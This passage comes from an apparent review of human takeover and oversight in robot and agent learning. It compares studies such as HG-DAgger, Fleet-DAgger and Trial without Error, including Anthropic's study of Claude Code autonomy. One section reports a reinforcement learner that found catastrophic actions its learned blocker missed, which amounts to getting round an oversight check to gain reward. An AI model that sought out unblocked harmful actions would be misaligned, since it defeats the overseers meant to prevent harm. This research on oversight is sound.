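None of this works with a human expert, who can't and shouldn't ignore a pedestrian she has seen. The alternative is to keep the well-informed expert and give the learner a memory. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot that pushes objects aside until it can grasp one. Its arm often hides the objects from the camera. The teacher always has access to the position of every object. The student sees the whole scene once at the start, receives the teacher's prediction of how the task will unfold, and then has to rely on partial views and its memory.

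One experiment compared two sources of labels for training a student, using 26,373 labels from each. With labels from the teacher's runs, the student succeeded in 66.7% of 511 simulated test scenes. With labels for states that the student had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Using four times as many labels from the teacher's runs raised success only to 78.8%. The final student, after three rounds of DAgger, reached 90.7%, compared with 96.7% for the teacher. Removing the student's memory lowered its success rate by 4.9 percentage points.

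On a real robot, the student succeeded in 90% of 40 trials and the teacher in 95%. The student took 67 seconds per trial and the teacher 193, because the teacher had to pull the arm away about 17 times to see the whole scene. The task suits this approach because the hidden objects were visible at the start and moved only when pushed. Even so, in simulation the student pushed an object out of the work area in 7.2% of the scenes, compared with 3.3% for the teacher.

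## How much expert time is used and what safety it buys

Takeover designs use an expert's time to prevent harm, so comparing them requires measuring both. Researchers measure each in several ways, and a design can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Measures of effort and harm

Many recent robot studies report the share of steps under expert control. *Easy-IIL* (2026), for example, divides the number of human actions by the total number of actions in the dataset. Other studies count takeovers, since each one interrupts whatever the expert was doing. Neither figure includes the time the expert spends watching, which in a human-gated design is the whole run.

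Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure that relates effort to output, called return on human effort:

return = (*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + human time),

where *M* people serve *N* robots. In their experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1. Human time, in hundreds of steps, covers takeovers and the resetting of robots that can't continue.

Suppose one person trains one robot for 10,000 steps at ten steps a second, and the robot completes 50 tasks under either kind of gating. With human gating, the person takes over 10 times for 30 steps each. With robot gating, the robot calls for help 40 times for 20 steps each, and the person spends another 10 seconds per call switching from other work and back.

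| Measure | Human-gated | Robot-gated |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under expert control | 3% | 8% |
| Takeovers | 10 | 40 |
| Time taken from the expert | 1,000 s | 480 s |
| Return on human effort | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Return if all of the expert's time counts | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Human gating takes about twice as much expert time as robot gating when time spent watching is counted, but less when it isn't. If each interruption took 25 seconds instead of 10, robot gating would take 1,080 seconds and lose its advantage. LazyDAgger's savings depended on switching time in the same way.

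Some researchers also ask people how hard the work felt. *Easy-IIL* averages six ratings, including mental demand and frustration, on scales from 0 to 100. In *BlenDAgger*'s user study, 14 non-experts used a similar questionnaire to rate its blended control and HG-DAgger.

The most direct measure of safety is the rate of harmful events, such as collisions per kilometre. Researchers also report how often the combined system fails during training and how often the learner succeeds alone afterwards. Task success, the main result for Reward-DAgger and many others, is a weak measure of safety because a robot that smashes a cup and one that stops before touching it both score zero.

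A low takeover rate isn't evidence of safety. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can make it less safe. The rate also depends on the gate's settings, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting it with a description of the detector and its calibration data.

### HG-DAgger: collisions with a human at the gate

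Kelly and colleagues counted collisions. Their learner drove a car along a one-way road with two 3-metre lanes. About every 30 metres, a stationary car stood in a randomly chosen lane. The learner chose a steering angle and a speed based on its own car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and to the next obstacle in each lane.

Each learner started with behavioral cloning on 10,000 human actions, then trained for five rounds that each added about 2,000 more. HG-DAgger collected fewer in its last round because its learner was driving safely without takeovers. On eight simulated obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger's collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than those of DAgger or behavioral cloning. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, perhaps because the human driver's labels got worse as the learner took more control.

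#### A doubt threshold from the driver's takeovers

Kelly and colleagues used an ensemble as the learner, and used the driver's takeovers to set the threshold above which its doubt was too high. They calculated doubt from the variances of the ensemble's outputs. For example, if the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The software recorded the doubt at each takeover, and the threshold was the average of the last quarter of these records. The latest takeovers matter most because the learner was by then close to its final version.

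If there were 16 takeovers and doubt at the last four was 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, the threshold would be their average, 0.05. An automatic gate with this threshold would have missed the takeovers at 0.03 and 0.04, which is a weakness of using an average. Kelly and colleagues tested whether the threshold predicted trouble rather than using it as a gate. They started the trained learner in simulated situations where doubt was above or below the threshold.

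| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The threshold clearly separated safer starts from more dangerous ones, but even the safer starts led to a collision about every 1.6 kilometres. The comparison may also overstate how well the threshold works, because some starting positions were apparently already off the road. They extended 6 metres to either side of the road's median, and the lanes were 3 metres wide.

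On 40 other layouts, Kelly and colleagues used doubt to predict which parts of the scene were clear road. Their doubt threshold was close to the best possible value. Tripling it made dangerous areas look safe, and dividing it by three did the reverse.

#### On a real car

In the tests with a real car, the expert could see the virtual obstacles and drove with a second steering wheel and set of pedals.

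| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The published rates imply that the cloned and DAgger learners each drove about a kilometre. If HG-DAgger's learner drove as far, its zero collisions are still compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometre. The test therefore can't distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger, although the difference in road departures between HG-DAgger and cloning is more convincing. HG-DAgger's steering was 21% closer to the human's than DAgger's was, when compared by how often each steering angle occurred.

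Kelly and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of labels. That leaves out the time HG-DAgger's driver spent watching without taking over.

### Saunders and colleagues: copying a person's veto

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to limit human oversight to the start of training. Their learner used reinforcement learning instead of imitating an expert. A person checked each action it proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The person's decisions also served as training data for a "Blocker", a network that predicts which actions the person would stop. Once the Blocker was accurate enough on examples held out from training, it replaced the person permanently.

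Researchers tested this approach in three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. Two of the researchers watched the games, which took about four and a half hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
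| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which would still mean 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed in a more worrying way. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which can earn more points than moving on. After 16 million frames, the learner learned to do this in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. A learner that seeks reward in effect searches for dangerous actions that won't be blocked, so low failure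 rates early in training may not last.

The Blocker also had to keep running, because a learner that received only a large penalty, without blocking, never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten, apparently because it kept losing what it had learned about avoiding that action.

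#### Why a safer learner can cost more to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of watching as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed.

For Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per attempt to enter the forbidden zone, collecting 120 examples of such attempts takes 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds (4.4 hours). Once the learner avoids the zone, it attempts to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. If its attempts had been that rare from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The estimate for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, is at least a year.

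They suggest calling the person only near danger or in unfamiliar places, much as robot-gated designs do, but this is safe only if the rule never misses a new kind of catastrophe. Their examples were also relatively easy, because the person could always prevent the catastrophe just before it happened.

### Fleet-DAgger: few supervisors for many robots

Sharing experts among several robots also makes better use of their time. Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with one common policy and ten supervisors. The supervisors were programs already trained on the tasks. At each step, the software ranked the robots by their need for help and assigned free supervisors to those ranked highest. Each takeover lasted at least five steps. If a robot fell or dropped its object, a supervisor had to spend five steps resetting it.

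The ranking method C.U.R. gives priority to robots waiting for a reset, then to those with high uncertainty, then to those likely to need a reset soon. Early in training, however, it leaves fallen robots waiting because, unlike resets, takeovers provide training data. C.U.R. completed more tasks during training than the other methods, with up to 8.8 times their return on human effort.

After training, the learners ran for another 10,000 steps without takeovers. Each cell gives completed tasks, then resets.

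| How supervisors were assigned in training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Handling a cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, no takeovers | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| At random | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
| By doubt | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |
| Expert program, for comparison | 894 / 115 | 293 / 1 | 21,609 / 1,202 |

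C.U.R. did best at walking, but its four-legged robots still fell 64 times where the expert's fell once. The learner trained with random assignment completed the most cube tasks. The learner trained without takeovers dropped the cube least often, but only because it accomplished almost nothing. It dropped the cube 7.5 times per completed task, compared with 0.4 times for C.U.R.

With a single supervisor, walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. Fifty supervisors achieved little more than 25, and return on human effort was highest with ten. However, this measure counts a fall mainly as five steps of human time, the same as the shortest takeover. A design could score well on it while breaking robots, unless the designer counted many more steps for each reset.

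The simulation also assumes that supervisors understand every robot's situation at once and switch between robots without delay. In a small physical trial, two members of the research team supervised four arms pushing cubes. C.U.R. still did best, by a small margin. The supervisors chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which made the learner's uncertainty a poorer guide to where it needed help.

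### Drivers correcting a speed assistant

Ordinary users also take over when nothing is dangerous. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) studied 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving simulator. The system controlled the car's speed on a 4.5 km rural road, and drivers could override it with the pedals or change its set speed.

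The adaptive version learned a new speed for each place where a driver had intervened. It extended each pedal correction backwards by half its length, up to three seconds, because drivers react late. It then averaged the driver's speed with the planned speed, because drivers overreact. If a driver accelerated between 400 and 500 metres along the road, the correction would start at 350 metres. If the driver reached 90 km/h where the system had planned 80, the system would aim for about 85 next time.

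Interventions were active for 54.68% of driving time with the fixed system and 22.97% with the adaptive one. Drivers controlled the car for less time than this, because a changed set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it stayed in force. Pedal use alone fell from 22.32% to 12.04%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of the 43 drivers preferred the adaptive system.

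In Schwager and colleagues' study, every participant tried the fixed system first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The participants were also recruited in-house. The study did not measure accidents, and its scenario never required a driver to intervene. The researchers decided against standard interactive imitation learning because it needs an expert who intervenes consistently, which ordinary drivers don't. Their system learned from accidental inputs, and some drivers found these hard to undo.

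### Takeover rates over time

Takeovers should become rarer as a learner improves. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience taught a robot to hang up mugs over three rounds of 25 runs each. The cumulative share of human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for the first operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the second and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. These figures understate recent progress because they include earlier rounds. If the second operator's rounds were equally long, human control averaged about 13% in the last two.

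A large fall in human control can also reflect a high starting point. *ARMADA* (2025) reduced human control by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but it needed more help than Sirius in the first round. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% less human intervention and 8.6% higher success than an earlier reinforcement-learning method. A program that guides the robot out of trouble took over part of the person's work. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), again measures success and the share of human-controlled steps.

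The amount of help a robot needs also depends on which situations it practises. In *Mulligan* (2026), the software selected situations where the robot did badly, so even a better learner could still need a lot of help. An operator watched all 1,009 training runs on three real tasks, and the robot and operator together completed 98% of them. The failures included mistakes the operator couldn't repair, such as knocking an object off the table.

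Public figures for vehicles are harder to interpret. The California DMV (2026), the state's vehicle regulator, reports more than 9 million miles of testing in the year to November 2025 and publishes records of when safety drivers took control. According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that analysed these data, the company Nuro drove 2,044 miles per takeover in 2024 and 646 in 2025. The drop could be due to worse software, harder roads or more cautious drivers.

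Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 driverless cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The assistants advise the cars but don't drive them, so this ratio measures staffing, not how often humans take over.

#### Software agents

Software agents hand control back by stopping to ask the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer code. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and success on their hardest tasks doubled.

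Across all users, supervision seems to change with experience. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They check fewer actions in advance and step in more often during the work, so a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse agent.

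On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. The models, users and tasks also changed during the study, so the fall in interventions doesn't show that the agent learned from them.

### The main studies compared

In six of the 13 rows below, researchers counted accidents or a stand-in for them, such as a fallen robot or a lost client. They measured only task success in another six, and only satisfaction in the remaining one. Only Kelly and colleagues counted collisions in tests with a real vehicle, and the obstacles were virtual.

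| Study | Expert | Expert burden | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, HG-DAgger | Human | Watching throughout; up to 20,000 labels | Collisions and road departures after training | None on the real car; 0.6 collisions per km in simulation from low-doubt starts |
| Zhu and colleagues, delayed takeovers | Human | More than 2,200 takeovers on the highway task | Crashes, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side | 34% of highway test drives, against 85% for HG-DAgger |
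| Saunders and colleagues | Human | About 4.5 hours of watching | Catastrophes during training | None in two games; 0.0001 per frame in the third |
| Hoque and colleagues, Fleet-DAgger | Programs | Ten supervisors for 100 robots | Falls and drops | 289 falls by the trained two-legged robots, against 115 by the expert |
| Menda and colleagues, pendulum | Formula | An action at every step | Unrecoverable states during training | None in 180 runs with the doubt rule |
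| Cohen and colleagues, travel agency | Simulated | 1.5% of steps | Clients who quit | None in 20 runs |
| Hoque and colleagues, ThriftyDAgger | Human | 4,153 of 10,000 training steps | Task success | 76 of 86 training runs; 73 of 100 alone |
| Cai and colleagues, AIM | Neural networks | 24% of steps | Task success | 82% on new roads |
| TimelyDAgger | Programs | Equal numbers of actions for all methods | Task success | 70%, against 47% for simulated human gating |
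| Teegavarapu and colleagues, backpack task | Human | 17 takeovers | Task success | 15 of 30 attempts |
| *Mulligan* | Human | Watching all 1,009 runs | Task success with the operator present | 98% |
| Anthropic, internal use | Human | 5.4 interventions per session, later 3.3 | Task success | Doubled on the hardest tasks |
| Schwager and colleagues | Human | Interventions active 55% of the time, later 23% | Not measured | Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 |
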